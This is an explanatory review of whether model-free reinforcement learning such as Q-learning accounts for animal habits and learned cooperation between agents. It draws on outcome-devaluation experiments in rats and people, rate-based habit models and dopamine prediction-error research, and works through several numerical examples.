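# Habit and deliberation: is model-free reinforcement learning a fair account of animal habits and of learned cooperation?

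## The claim that learned cooperation is habit, and the terms it depends on

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, whether an animal or a computer program, can learn what to do from reward and punishment. Its methods grew partly out of psychologists' experiments on conditioning, and since the mid-1990s neuroscientists have used them to explain how brains learn. This work led to the proposal that an animal acting from habit relies on *model-free learning*, meaning that it has learned how good its actions are from the rewards it experienced, without learning what the actions lead to. If so, a program that learns this way might serve as a model of habit, and one that learns this way to cooperate with a partner might serve as a model of social habit.

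In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of software agents in two simple games. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can use a beam to remove each other from play for a while. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught. Each agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns by trial and error to estimate how much reward each available move will eventually bring. Leibo and colleagues wrote that DQN belongs to a class of algorithms generally considered "the leading candidate theory of animal habit-learning". They concluded that their model covers only the part of cooperative behaviour that arises "'by habit' as opposed to conscious deliberation".

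In context, this remark limits what the model is supposed to explain. It comes just after an admission that such simple agents have nothing inside them that corresponds directly to trust, emotion or concern for others, the factors social psychologists use to explain who cooperates. But the remark also claims that what the agents do learn is habit.

Leibo and colleagues cited three works in support. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) argued that certain dopamine-releasing neurons in the monkey midbrain signal the same kind of error that drives these algorithms. Their article is about predicting reward and makes no argument about habits. The link to habit comes from *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, in which Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that the brain has two systems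 for choosing actions and that the habitual one works by model-free learning. *Reinforcement learning in the brain* (Niv, 2009) is a review that reports this proposal, which Niv co-wrote, so the habit reading rests on one influential idea rather than two independent findings. Its proposers were also more guarded than "leading theory" suggests. In *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) wrote that model-free theories offer "only an incomplete picture of action control in the brain".

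Three years later, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) applied the same reasoning to social conventions in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*. They trained 24 agents that had to settle on a berry colour to plant together, and took the result to suggest that "habit-like cognition rather than explicit reasoning" may support some human conventions. They borrow an example from the philosopher David Hume, of two men who fall into a common stroke while rowing a boat, without any promise between them. They contrast this with the economist Thomas Schelling's experiment, in which people had to say where in New York they would meet a partner they could not contact. Most named Grand Central Station, an answer they had to reach by thinking about what the other person would think. Each of Köster and colleagues' networks chose actions directly,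 rather than by Q-learning, and also estimated how promising the current situation was and had a memory of recent events. Both papers use methods from the wider model-free class, so the habit reading has to hold for that class if it is to cover both.

### From stimulus and response to habits and goals

The idea that reward can build behaviour without any grasp of consequences is much older than reinforcement learning algorithms. Edward Thorndike's *law of effect*, from the early twentieth century, holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in a situation where reward has followed it. On this account, reward strengthens a bond between the situation and the response, and the animal learns only that bond, which does not include the reward itself. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, recall that the favourite analogy of the theorists who followed him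 was a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming signals to outgoing movements.

Edward Tolman thought this account far too simple to explain how a rat learns a maze. He held that the rat learns a "cognitive map", a layout of the place that it can use to find its way. His evidence included latent learning, in which rats that had wandered through a maze without finding any reward later learned the way to food faster than rats new to the maze. Dolan and Dayan describe another case that is harder to explain by a special talent for navigation. Experimenters trained thirsty animals to press a lever, some for water and some for a salt solution. When the animals were later deprived of salt, those that had worked for the salt solution pressed more than those that had worked for water, although the lever now delivered nothing. They had learned during training that the lever gave them something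 salty, even though the saltiness made no difference to them then.

For a while the two camps argued mostly over mazes. Drummond and Niv (2020), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, credit Robert Rescorla, Ruth Colwill, Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine with pointing out that the two accounts make opposite predictions about lever pressing. If a rat presses because it expects food, it should press less once it no longer wants the food, or once pressing no longer produces it. If it presses because of a bond between situation and response, neither change should matter, at least at first.

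This led to the criteria that Dickinson and others worked out in the 1980s. A *goal-directed action* is one that the animal chooses because it knows what outcome the action leads to and currently wants that outcome. A *habit* is a response that a situation triggers because of past learning, and that persists when the animal no longer wants the outcome or the outcome no longer depends on the response. Experimenters can apply both definitions to a rat because the test is how the animal behaves after either of these changes, and it doesn't have to report anything.

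In the laboratory, the word "habit" still carried some of its everyday meaning. Niv explains that inflexible responding got the name because it often appeared after long training, which fitted the everyday notion. Dolan and Dayan also list "automaticity" among the marks of habitual control and "active deliberation" among those of goal-directed control, alongside properties that an experimenter can actually measure, such as inflexibility. Here, *deliberation* means choosing by consulting predicted consequences at the time of choice, whether or not the chooser is conscious of doing so.

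Daw and colleagues gave the old contrast a computational form. *Model-based choice* works out the value of an action from a learned model of its consequences, such as that pressing a lever drops a pellet and going to the tray then lets me eat it. They compare this to searching a branching tree of possible futures, which is slow and prone to error when the tree is deep, but adjusts at once if pellets lose their appeal. The model-free alternative looks up a *cached value*, a stored estimate of the long-run reward that follows an action, which changes only through new experience. This is quick, but the stored number contains no information about the particular outcome that produced it.

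### What a Q-learner stores

The algorithm that Leibo and colleagues used goes back to the doctoral thesis of Christopher Watkins in 1989. Q-learning keeps a cached value, written Q(s,a), for each action *a* in each situation *s*, and corrects it after every step:

new Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the agent's new situation, and max Q(s′,a′) is the cached value of the best action *a′* available there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones, and the learning rate α sets how much a single experience changes the estimate. The quantity in square brackets is the *temporal-difference error*, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value the agent now expects, minus the value it expected before. If the outcome is better than expected, the error is positive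 and the value of the action goes up.

Daw and colleagues explain their theory with a hungry rat that has to press a lever and then visit a food tray. Suppose all values start at 0, α is 0.5, γ is 1 and a pellet is worth 1. On the first trial, the press earns nothing and leads to a situation whose value is still 0, so the value of pressing stays at 0, while the value of visiting the tray rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the press still earns nothing itself, but it leads to a situation now worth 0.5, so the value of pressing rises to 0.25. After the third trial it is 0.5. Value has spread backward from the pellet to the lever, one step at a time, and the rat (or program) has never had to represent the fact that levers release pellets. You also can't tell from the value 0.5 whether the reward was food or water.

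The rule includes a term for the next situation, *s′*, but the agent waits until *s′* has happened before using it to correct its estimate of an action's value. Niv makes the general point that the environment supplies the information a model would otherwise have to provide. A Q-learner can therefore act in a far-sighted way without predicting future situations. Leibo and colleagues normally set γ at 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away still carries about 37 per cent of its full weight.

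An agent's *policy* is the rule, stored in a table or a network, that gives its action in each situation. These agents' policy was to take the action with the highest value, except for a share of random moves that fell during training from all moves to one in ten. Gathering and Wolfpack have far too many different screens for a table with a row for each, so a neural network computed the values, which is why the method is called "deep".

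### What counts as cooperating

In a *social dilemma*, temptation or fear gives each party a reason not to cooperate, though all do better if all cooperate. Game theorists usually describe it with four payoffs. Each player gets R, the reward, if both cooperate, and P, the punishment, if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. For a game to count as a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues require that R > P, R > S, and 2R > T + S. The last condition means that steady cooperation beats taking turns exploiting each other. They also require a motive to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). Their three standard examples differ in which motive is present.

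| Game | R | P | S | T | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Fear |

In these textbook versions, a player picks "cooperate" or "defect". The agents in Gathering could only step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still or fire the beam. Leibo and colleagues classed a policy as cooperative if it seldom fired, and R, P, S and T became the long-run rewards that pairs of policies earned against each other. This changes what "cooperation by habit" can mean, because the agent has cached values for steps and shots but none for cooperating. "Cooperative" is an observer's description of its overall pattern of actions. The agent receives only its own reward and treats the other player as part of its surroundings, without reasoning about what the other is learning.

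### The links in the claim

The argument is that cooperation agents learn through deep Q-learning is habit and not deliberation, because deep Q-learning is model-free and model-free learning explains animal habits.

The learning rule in deep Q-learning is model-free by definition, because it never estimates which situation follows from which action. This doesn't guarantee that the trained network is model-free, since the network may have learned structure that the rule doesn't specify.

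Psychologists have not settled whether model-free learning explains animal habits. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, note that the classic definition of habit in their field is still an association between a stimulus and a response, much as Thorndike had it. A Q-learner instead stores an estimate of each action's value and chooses by comparing the estimates. The two kinds of learner are easy to confuse because both rely on the past rather than on current goals. But a pure stimulus-response habit contains no values to compare, and it could in principle form through repetition alone.

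The conclusion would not follow even if both premises held. A theory that explains habits may also describe other things, so an agent that fits the theory need not be acting from habit. The argument also changes subject twice before it reaches "conscious deliberation". Calling an algorithm model-free describes how an agent learned, while calling a response habitual means that the agent now chooses without foresight. Denying that a choice is conscious is a claim about awareness, which neither the Q-learning rule nor Dickinson's criteria mention.

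In practice, any of these three things can occur without the others. People may use reasoning to arrive at a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, and later follow it without thinking. Köster and colleagues allow for this case, in which a model guided the learning but the choice no longer involves foresight. They also tested whether their own agents would switch conventions quickly when the mix of players changed, as model-based agents should. The agents did not, but the test would have been pointless if model-free training alone determined how a network chooses.

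Awareness is tied even more loosely to whether behaviour is habitual or goal-directed. A smoker who wants to quit can light the next cigarette out of habit while fully aware of doing so. Köster and colleagues concede in a footnote that well-practised behaviour, automatic enough to survive distraction, can still be model-based. Melnikoff and colleagues treat awareness and control as partly independent, though the two tend to occur together because it is hard to control a process one does not know is running. A rat passes the test for goal-directed action if it stops pressing for food it no longer wants, whatever it was conscious of.

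In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's announcement of the 2017 work for general readers, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) wrote that the trained agents approximate "homo economicus", the rational chooser of economic theory. Such agents could still be acting from habit, because Daw and colleagues hold that both of their controllers pursue "identical rational ends" and that cached values are a way to reach them with less computation. In a world that stays the same, a Q-learner with accurate values and a planner with an accurate model will make the same choices, so we cannot tell which kind two agents are from how often they cooperate. Finding out requires reducing the worth of something they have learned to work for.

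## The devaluation test: what Q-learning predicts and what rats and people do

Psychologists test for habit by *outcome devaluation*. They make an outcome unwanted, then see whether the animal still performs the action that used to earn it. A small numerical example shows why a learner that relies on cached values should carry on at first, while one that uses a model should stop.

Suppose a rat presses a lever, a pellet appears, and the rat takes it. Eating the pellet gives a reward of 1, the press itself gives none, and γ is 0.9. For simplicity, assume the rat always takes the pellet. After enough training, Q(take) settles at 1 and Q(press) at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The experimenter then removes the lever, feeds the rat pellets and makes it ill afterwards, until eating a pellet gives a reward of −1.

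A model-based chooser has learned that pressing produces a pellet. It combines this with the pellet's new worth and values pressing at 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 before it presses again. (If it could leave the pellet in the tray, pressing would be worth 0, which is still no reason to press.) The Q-learner has not learned what pressing produces, and the rat has not pressed since it fell ill, so Q(press) is still 0.9.

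Suppose the experimenter now puts the lever back and it delivers pellets as before. With a learning rate α of 0.1, eating one bad pellet lowers Q(take) to 1 + 0.1 × (−1 − 1) = 0.8. Q(press) doesn't fall until the next press, which leads to a situation now worth 0.8. It then becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.8 − 0.9) = 0.882.

| | After training | After the illness, before any new press | After one bad pellet and one more press |
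|---|---|---|---|
| Q(take) | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Q(press) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.882 |
| Value of pressing, worked out from a model | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

If the rat kept eating every pellet, Q(take) would fall below zero with the seventh pellet, and Q(press) with the seventeenth press. A higher learning rate would reduce these numbers, but at any learning rate the rat has to press again before Q(press) can change.

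### Why the test runs without pellets

If the lever delivered devalued pellets during the test, a Q-learner would eventually stop pressing, as a planner would, and the experimenter could not tell them apart. *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) compared rats that had an aversion to sucrose pellets with controls that did not. While the levers delivered nothing, the two groups pressed equally often. Once presses earned pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the controls. In both tests the rats mostly chose the lever that matched the signal they were getting, so general confusion does not explain why the aversion made no difference when the levers delivered nothing.

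Experimenters therefore run the test in *extinction*, with the lever present but no longer producing anything. Perez and Dickinson (2019) point out in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* that any effect of the devaluation must then come from what the animal learned during training. Pressing declines in extinction even without devaluation, and it would in a Q-learner too. If an unrewarded press leads to nothing of value, Q(press) drops from 0.9 to 0.81 and then to about 0.73, whether or not the pellets have been devalued. The test therefore needs a comparison group that still likes its pellets. Q-learning predicts that both groups will slow down at the same pace.

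Devaluation takes some days. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), rats had fifteen minutes with one food and then an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. On alternate days they had another food and a harmless injection of saline. After the first two-day cycle, the experimenters moved the procedure into the training chambers, with the levers retracted. A Q-learner could learn there that the food is bad to eat, and Q(take) might fall to −1, but Q(press) would stay at 0.9 because there was no lever to press.

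### Rats that stop pressing

The first attempts to show that rats press a lever for the sake of the food all failed. Perez and Dickinson list three, from 1974 to 1980, in which rats kept pressing for food that the experimenters had devalued. Adams and Dickinson were the first to succeed, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, and gave them the other kind regardless of what they did. Then they withdrew the lever and made the rats averse to one of the two kinds, until they refused to eat it.

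For some rats, the pellet paired with illness was the one they had earned by pressing the lever, and for others it was the free one. Both groups had been ill and had developed an aversion to a food they knew from the chamber, so a general loss of appetite or a dislike of the chamber would have affected them equally. When the lever was returned in extinction, with no pellets delivered, the rats with an aversion to the earned pellet pressed less than the others.

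Q-learning gets this result wrong because a Q-learner's value for pressing would have been the same in both groups, as neither had pressed the lever since the illness. The rats must have known which food the lever delivered and used that knowledge when they returned to it. Later experiments found the same sensitivity to devaluation in monkeys and people, so a theory of action that contains only cached values fails for all three species.

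Perez and Dickinson trace the failure of the earlier attempts to how the rats had earned their food. The earlier experimenters had used an *interval schedule*, in which a pellet becomes available after some time and the next press collects it. Nectar works like this, because an emptied flower needs time to refill. Adams and Dickinson used a *ratio schedule*, in which every press has the same chance of producing a pellet, however long the animal has waited.

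Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared ratio and interval schedules in 1983. In one pair of groups, they matched each ratio-trained rat's chance of a pellet per press to that of a partner on an interval schedule. In another pair, they matched pellets per minute instead. In both comparisons, devaluation reduced pressing only in the ratio-trained rats. Several laboratories have since repeated the finding.

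If the schedules are matched so that each press is equally likely to produce food, pressing should have the same cached value on both under Q-learning, and both groups should ignore the devaluation. Only the interval-trained rats ignored it, and nothing in the algorithm explains the difference. Niv and colleagues had developed a model-free theory that does distinguish the schedules. It explains why animals press more slowly on an interval schedule, where pressing faster produces little extra food. But as Perez and Dickinson note, a theory in which every value is model-free cannot explain why only one group responds to devaluation.

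### How training turns an action into a habit

In 1982 Adams reported that rats on ratio schedules also become insensitive to devaluation after enough training. Lightly trained rats pressed less for a pellet they no longer wanted, but heavily trained rats kept pressing. This is the classic evidence that practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit, and other experimenters have replicated the result several times.

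Q-learning predicts that overtrained rats will be insensitive to devaluation, but not that they will be sensitive to it earlier in training. A Q-learner is insensitive to devaluation from the first value it stores, and further training only brings Q(press) closer to 0.9. If cached values control the overtrained rat's behavior, something else must control it early in training. Daw and colleagues added a rule for the switch between the two, but that rule is not part of Q-learning and needs its own evidence.

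Long training does not always produce a habit. Jonkman and colleagues found in 2010 that rats stayed sensitive to devaluation through twenty sessions on an interval schedule. In the same year, Kosaki and Dickinson trained one group of rats with two levers, each earning a different food. A second group had one lever and received the other food free, at a matched rate. After twenty sessions, the rats with one lever ignored devaluation, while those with two levers pressed less for the devalued food. They did so even when tested with only one lever, so the difference came from their training, not from having a choice during the test. In an earlier experiment by Holland, rats with two levers that earned the same food did form habits. A Q-learner with two levers would store a cached value for each, and neither value would change when illness devalued one of the foods.

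*Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) describes a logical weakness in all this evidence of habit. Experimenters conclude that a rat acts from habit when they find no difference between devalued and control groups. But a rat might also fail to adjust because it is confused, has forgotten which lever earns which food, or cannot connect what it knows with what it wants. In each case a goal-directed process is working badly, and no habit need be involved. A case for habit should therefore include positive evidence of a second process.

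### Taking the habit away

The best evidence of this kind comes from lesions, or deliberate damage to a small part of the brain. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) damaged rats' dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of a large structure deep in the brain. They then trained these rats, along with rats given sham surgery, to press a lever for sucrose on interval schedules, which normally produce habits. Some rats in each group then learned an aversion to sucrose. These rats cut their sucrose consumption by a similar amount in both groups, so the lesion did not affect the aversion.

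In extinction, the rats with sham surgery pressed whether or not they still liked sucrose, while the rats with lesions pressed less if they had the aversion. A second experiment added rats with damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum. These rats were as insensitive to devaluation as the sham group, so the effect did not come from striatal damage in general.

This result is hard to explain as confusion, since it would be odd if brain damage made confused rats more sensible. The natural reading is that the interval-trained rats could learn what the lever earned, but a process that relies on the dorsolateral striatum normally keeps this knowledge from controlling their pressing. Balleine and Dezfouli suggest instead that habitual responses are fast and may be over before a slower evaluation has begun, so removing them may give the rat time to consider the outcome. Both explanations need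 a habit process in the dorsolateral striatum, but that process could store either a cached value or a link between situation and response that carries no value. Either would produce the pattern that Yin and colleagues found.

Rats' behavior when the devalued food returns also suggests two processes. According to Balleine and Dezfouli, overtrained rats stop pressing about as quickly as lightly trained ones once the lever delivers food they dislike. A Q-learner with a fixed learning rate would also adjust equally fast after long and short training, because the size of its updates depends only on its prediction errors. But if experimenters damage or inactivate the brain network behind goal-directed action, rats continue to press even for food they refuse to eat. Much of an intact rat's quick adjustment therefore seems to come from the goal-directed system, so we can infer little about how fast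 habits change from how quickly intact rats stop.

Another result fits cached values well. Perez and Dickinson describe an experiment in which Thrailkill and Bouton moved rats to a different but familiar chamber between training and test. After long training, when the rats no longer responded to devaluation, the move reduced their pressing. After short training, devaluation had the same effect in either chamber. A Q-learner stores its values by situation, so one would expect its habits to weaken in a different place. The older stimulus-response theory predicts this equally well.

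### Breaking the link between press and pellet

An experimenter can also make pressing pointless without devaluing the food. In *contingency degradation*, pellets start to arrive without a press as well as after one. In a version Hammond devised for rats in 1980, the first press in any second had a fixed chance of producing food, and each second without a press could also end in free food. When the two chances were equal, the rats gained nothing by pressing, and they stopped.

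Whether a Q-learner gives up pressing depends on whether it keeps a value for doing nothing. If it does, the free pellets raise the value of waiting until it equals the value of pressing, and the preference for pressing fades. If it tracks only the value of a press, it keeps pressing, because presses yield as much food as before. Real rats also have less time to press because they spend some of it eating the free food.

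Balleine and Dickinson dealt with that problem in 1998. Their rats learned to press for one of two foods, with a 0.05 chance of food per press. Then the experimenters added free food, with a 0.05 chance in every second without a press. Some rats got the same food they were earning, and others got a different one. Both groups had the same amount of free food, but the rats whose free food matched what they were earning pressed less.

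A Q-learner would not show this difference. Free sugar and free grain would raise the value of waiting equally if the rat likes them equally, because a cached value contains no record of which food produced it. The rats evidently tracked what their presses added to the supply of each food.

*Omission* is a harsher version, in which free pellets arrive on their own and each press cancels or delays one. An animal that understands this should stop pressing at once. A Q-learner has to learn to stop, but it can do so from ordinary experience because it experiences the new consequences whenever it presses. For example, suppose Q(press) starts at 0.9 and Q(wait) at 0, and a press now earns nothing while a wait earns a pellet worth 1. With α at 0.1 and later rewards ignored, Q(wait) exceeds Q(press) after seven tries of each.

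Unlike devaluation without pellets, omission should change a Q-learner's behaviour, slowly at first and as fast as its learning rate allows. A rat that took somewhat longer to stop pressing after heavy training would still be consistent with Q-learning. If it kept cancelling its own food for hundreds of presses, that would count against Q-learning unless its learning rate was tiny, and the rat would look more like an animal with a fixed bond between lever and press.

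### A rival account based on rates

The reward schedule, the length of training and the number of levers all affect whether a rat forms a habit, and Q-learning explains none of these effects. Perez and Dickinson propose that all three effects arise from how closely the rat's rate of pressing has correlated with its rate of reward.

On a ratio schedule, the pellet rate *Y* is proportional to the press rate *B*:

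Y = nB

where *n* is the chance that a press pays. On an interval schedule, a widely accepted formula is

Y = B / (tB + a)

where *t* is the average interval and *a* depends on the conditions of the experiment. Take an interval of 30 seconds and set *a* at 1. A rat that presses 30 times a minute then gets about 1.88 pellets a minute. If it doubles its effort to 60 presses, it gets about 1.94. On a ratio schedule, twice the presses would have earned it twice the food.

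In Perez and Dickinson's model, the animal remembers the last 400 seconds as twenty slices of 20 seconds each. It compares the number of presses with the number of pellets across the slices and computes their correlation. A running combination of recent and older correlations gives the strength of goal-directed control, *g*. Alongside it is a habit strength, *h*, which goes up after a rewarded press and down after an unrewarded one, in proportion to the *reward prediction error*, the gap between reward received and reward expected. The tendency to press depends on the sum

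I × g + h

where *I* is 1 while the animal wants the outcome and 0 once it does not. Devaluation removes *g* and leaves *h* alone.

The model reproduces the schedule effect. In simulations of the 1983 experiment, *g* reached about 0.4 by the third ratio session and stayed close to zero on the matched interval schedule. The rats' behaviour also supports adding the two strengths together. After devaluation, the ratio-trained rats still pressed at about the same rate as the interval-trained ones, as expected if both groups had the same habit strength and only the ratio group had the second strength as well.

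Overtraining lowers *g* because pressing becomes fast and steady as a habit grows. The slices of memory then all contain similar numbers of presses, leaving little variation for the pellets to correlate with. Training with two levers that earn different foods prevents this. Kosaki and Dickinson's rats switched levers about every ten seconds, so each lever had stretches with presses and pellets and stretches with neither. If both levers earn the same food, pellets keep coming while the rat is at the other lever and the correlation disappears, which fits Holland's result.

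Schedules with a fixed interval provided a further test. Rats on these schedules pause after each pellet and respond faster as the next one falls due. Because their response rate keeps changing, the model predicts that they will stay goal-directed. DeRusso and colleagues had already found in 2010 that behavior stayed goal-directed after training with fixed intervals, while equally long training with unpredictable intervals led to habit.

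People seem to be sensitive to rates as well. In *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation between response rate and reward rate*, participants responded faster on ratio than on interval schedules, whether the experimenters matched the chance of reward per response or the rewards per minute. Participants responded at similar rates on two interval schedules that had similar correlations between response rate and reward rate but different chances of reward per response. However, the experiment did not show that the faster responses were more goal-directed.

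Perez and Dickinson acknowledge the model's failures. It predicts that animals will press equally fast on both schedules after long training, but the difference in rates usually persists. It also cannot learn that a lever earns sugar under one light and grain under another, which rats can learn while remaining sensitive to devaluation. Most of the results it explains were already known when Perez and Dickinson built it, so those results are weaker evidence for the model than successful predictions would be.

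The model replaces the planning half of Daw and colleagues' theory with a memory for correlations, but it is still compatible with the claim that habits are model-free, because its habit half is a model-free rule that learns from reward prediction errors. It differs from their theory in how it explains when habits take over. In this model, an animal could have accurate cached values for pressing and remain goal-directed, as long as its efforts noticeably affect how much reward it gets.

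### Trying to give people habits

By 2018, only one experiment had produced habits in people through overtraining, although this should be easy if overtraining produces habits in rats. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had 31 people press buttons for snacks in a brain scanner, for either one day or three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. Those trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those trained for three days were less sensitive to its loss of appeal.

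De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five attempts to get such an effect, two of which repeated the snack experiment as closely as possible. In the other three, people pressed pedals to avoid shocks or loud noises, or pressed keys to earn coins. The experimenters devalued these outcomes by disconnecting a shock electrode, removing an earpiece or announcing that some of the coins were now worthless.

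| Task | People | Training compared | Did longer training reduce sensitivity to devaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | No |
| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | No consistent effect |
| Earning coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | No |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | No |
| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | No |

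In the shock experiment, responses to the signal for the disconnected electrode fell by 74 per cent on average, compared with 2 per cent for the electrode that still worked. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training. People with 48 trials per signal differed somewhat from those with 4, but people with 96 did not, although a habit that grows with practice should have made them differ at least as much. In the coin and snack experiments, the data were about four times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one, which is moderate evidence that it had none.

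There are possible explanations for the failure to induce habits through longer training. De Wit and colleagues reminded people every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more snacks, while Tricomi's participants heard this only on the first day. The noise and stress of a scanner may also have weakened people's goal-directed control. People did make some responses for devalued outcomes, particularly in the snack experiments, so they may have had habits whose strength did not depend on the amount of training. Still, if 11,000 presses over three days are not enough, habits in people either form much more slowly than the rat experiments suggest or are much easier to override.

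In Amsterdam, the group with longer training agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to", but they adjusted to the devaluation as well as the others did. Although the finding is modest and rests on a single questionnaire item, it suggests that an action can come to feel automatic while still depending on whether the person wants its outcome.

Five years later, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, moved the experiment out of the laboratory. They suspected that people need more days, more natural surroundings and the freedom to do something else in order to form habits. Participants installed a phone game in which they could land a spaceship on a planet at any time and dig for gold worth real money. Each visit took eight to ten seconds, cost one unit of gold and yielded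 fifteen units about one time in three. On the third day for one group, and on the tenth for two others, players received a message that their warehouse was full, so further visits that day could only lose money.

The longer-trained players were less sensitive to this change. The coefficients of Gera and colleagues' statistical model imply that visits fell from the day before by about 88 per cent for players with the shorter training, and by 77 and 72 per cent for the two groups with the longer training. So even after ten days, people gave up roughly three-quarters of their visits once these no longer earned a reward.

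The result also depends on how it is measured. Gera and colleagues had planned to score how far each individual adapted, and the shorter and longer training groups scored almost the same, at 0.47 and 0.45. An exploratory analysis suggested that the longer-trained players were a mixture of two types, one habitual and one goal-directed, which would explain why the averages hardly differed. Because this analysis was not planned in advance, the two types are still a hypothesis. The phone game is the best demonstration so far that practice can build habits in people, but the shift it shows from goal-directed to habitual behavior is far from complete.

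It is also unclear whether the laboratory tasks measure the same thing. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, compared how 208 people scored on the same six habit tasks. Two tasks used devaluation, one used contingency degradation, and two new ones tested whether repetition alone builds habits. The sixth was a two-step decision task, used to estimate how far a person relies on model-free learning. If all six measured a general tendency to form habits, people who scored high on one should have scored high on the others.

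Scores on the different tasks were at most weakly correlated. The strongest correlation between scores based on people's choices was −0.09, and the highest between those based on reaction times was 0.20. Each task was also at most weakly related to what people reported about their habits in daily life. Nebe and colleagues did reproduce the main effects of the earlier studies, including insensitivity to devaluation in the snack task, so their participants were not unusual. But they could not say how consistently each task measures the same person on different occasions, so the correlations may be weak because the scores are unreliable.

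These low correlations matter for the claim that habits are model-free, because many researchers use the estimate from the two-step task to measure habit. De Wit and colleagues review three earlier studies that compared this estimate with devaluation tests. People who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better when an outcome lost its value, as the theory predicts. But their reliance on model-free learning was unrelated to whether they kept working for an outcome they no longer wanted.

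## Dopamine as a temporal-difference error: the evidence and the challenge to it

Devaluation tests leave open whether habits store values, but neuroscience offers a separate argument that they do. An animal with cached values needs an error signal to correct them, and since the 1990s many neuroscientists have held that dopamine carries such a signal. Dopamine is a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release, much of it into the striatum.

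The signal they have in mind is the temporal-difference error, in a simpler form than the one in Q-learning because it leaves out actions:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here V is the cached value of a situation and *r* is the reward just received. After each step, the learner adds α × δ to V(now).

Suppose a tone sounds and, after a short delay, a drop of juice worth 1 arrives. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, with all values starting at 0. The tone comes at unpredictable times, so for simplicity assume that the value of waiting for it stays at 0. On the first trial, the only error occurs when the juice arrives. This error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and it raises the value of the delay to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from tone to delay produces an error of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which raises the value of the tone to 0.25, and the error at the juice shrinks to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. On the third trial, the start of the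 tone produces an error for the first time, because the animal moves from a situation worth 0 to one worth 0.25.

| Trial | Error when the tone starts | Error when the delay starts | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, but no juice comes | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The errors in each rewarded trial add up to 1. Learning therefore moves the surprise back to the earliest event that predicts the juice, without reducing the total.

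### Recording and stimulating dopamine neurons

Schultz, Dayan and Montague saw this pattern in recordings from monkeys. When juice came without warning, the neurons fired a brief burst. Once a monkey had learned that a cue predicted the juice, the burst came at the cue, and the juice no longer affected firing. If the juice failed to arrive, firing dropped below its normal rate at about the time the juice was due. This dip is the most informative part of the pattern, because nothing happens at that moment except that the expected juice doesn't arrive.

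*Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (Bech, Crochet and colleagues, 2023) describes later recordings in which the dopamine burst grows with the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, so a partly predicted reward produces an intermediate burst. Neighbouring inhibitory neurons follow the expected reward and subtract from the dopamine neurons' response, which makes them a plausible source of the term −V(now). The fit is less close in mice, where the burst at a fully predicted reward shrinks but usually doesn't disappear, perhaps because mice are worse at judging time or had less training than the monkeys.

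The dopamine signal may also be richer than a single number. In 2020 Dabney and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in mice differ in how large a reward must be before they fire more than usual. Together, such neurons could teach an animal the whole range of rewards to expect, not only the average. In 2025 Lowet and colleagues reported that neurons in the mouse striatum carry information about how variable a reward is. Destroying these neurons' dopamine supply disrupted that information but left information about the average reward intact, which is odd if dopamine mainly teaches the average.

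Recordings show only that dopamine rises and falls with the error. To test whether it causes learning, researchers use optogenetics, making neurons sensitive to light and then switching them on or off through an optical fibre. Bech and colleagues describe mice that learned to press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons, and some kept pressing even when each press also shocked their feet. This shows that dopamine can reinforce an action, but the same result would be expected if dopamine signalled reward itself rather than the error.

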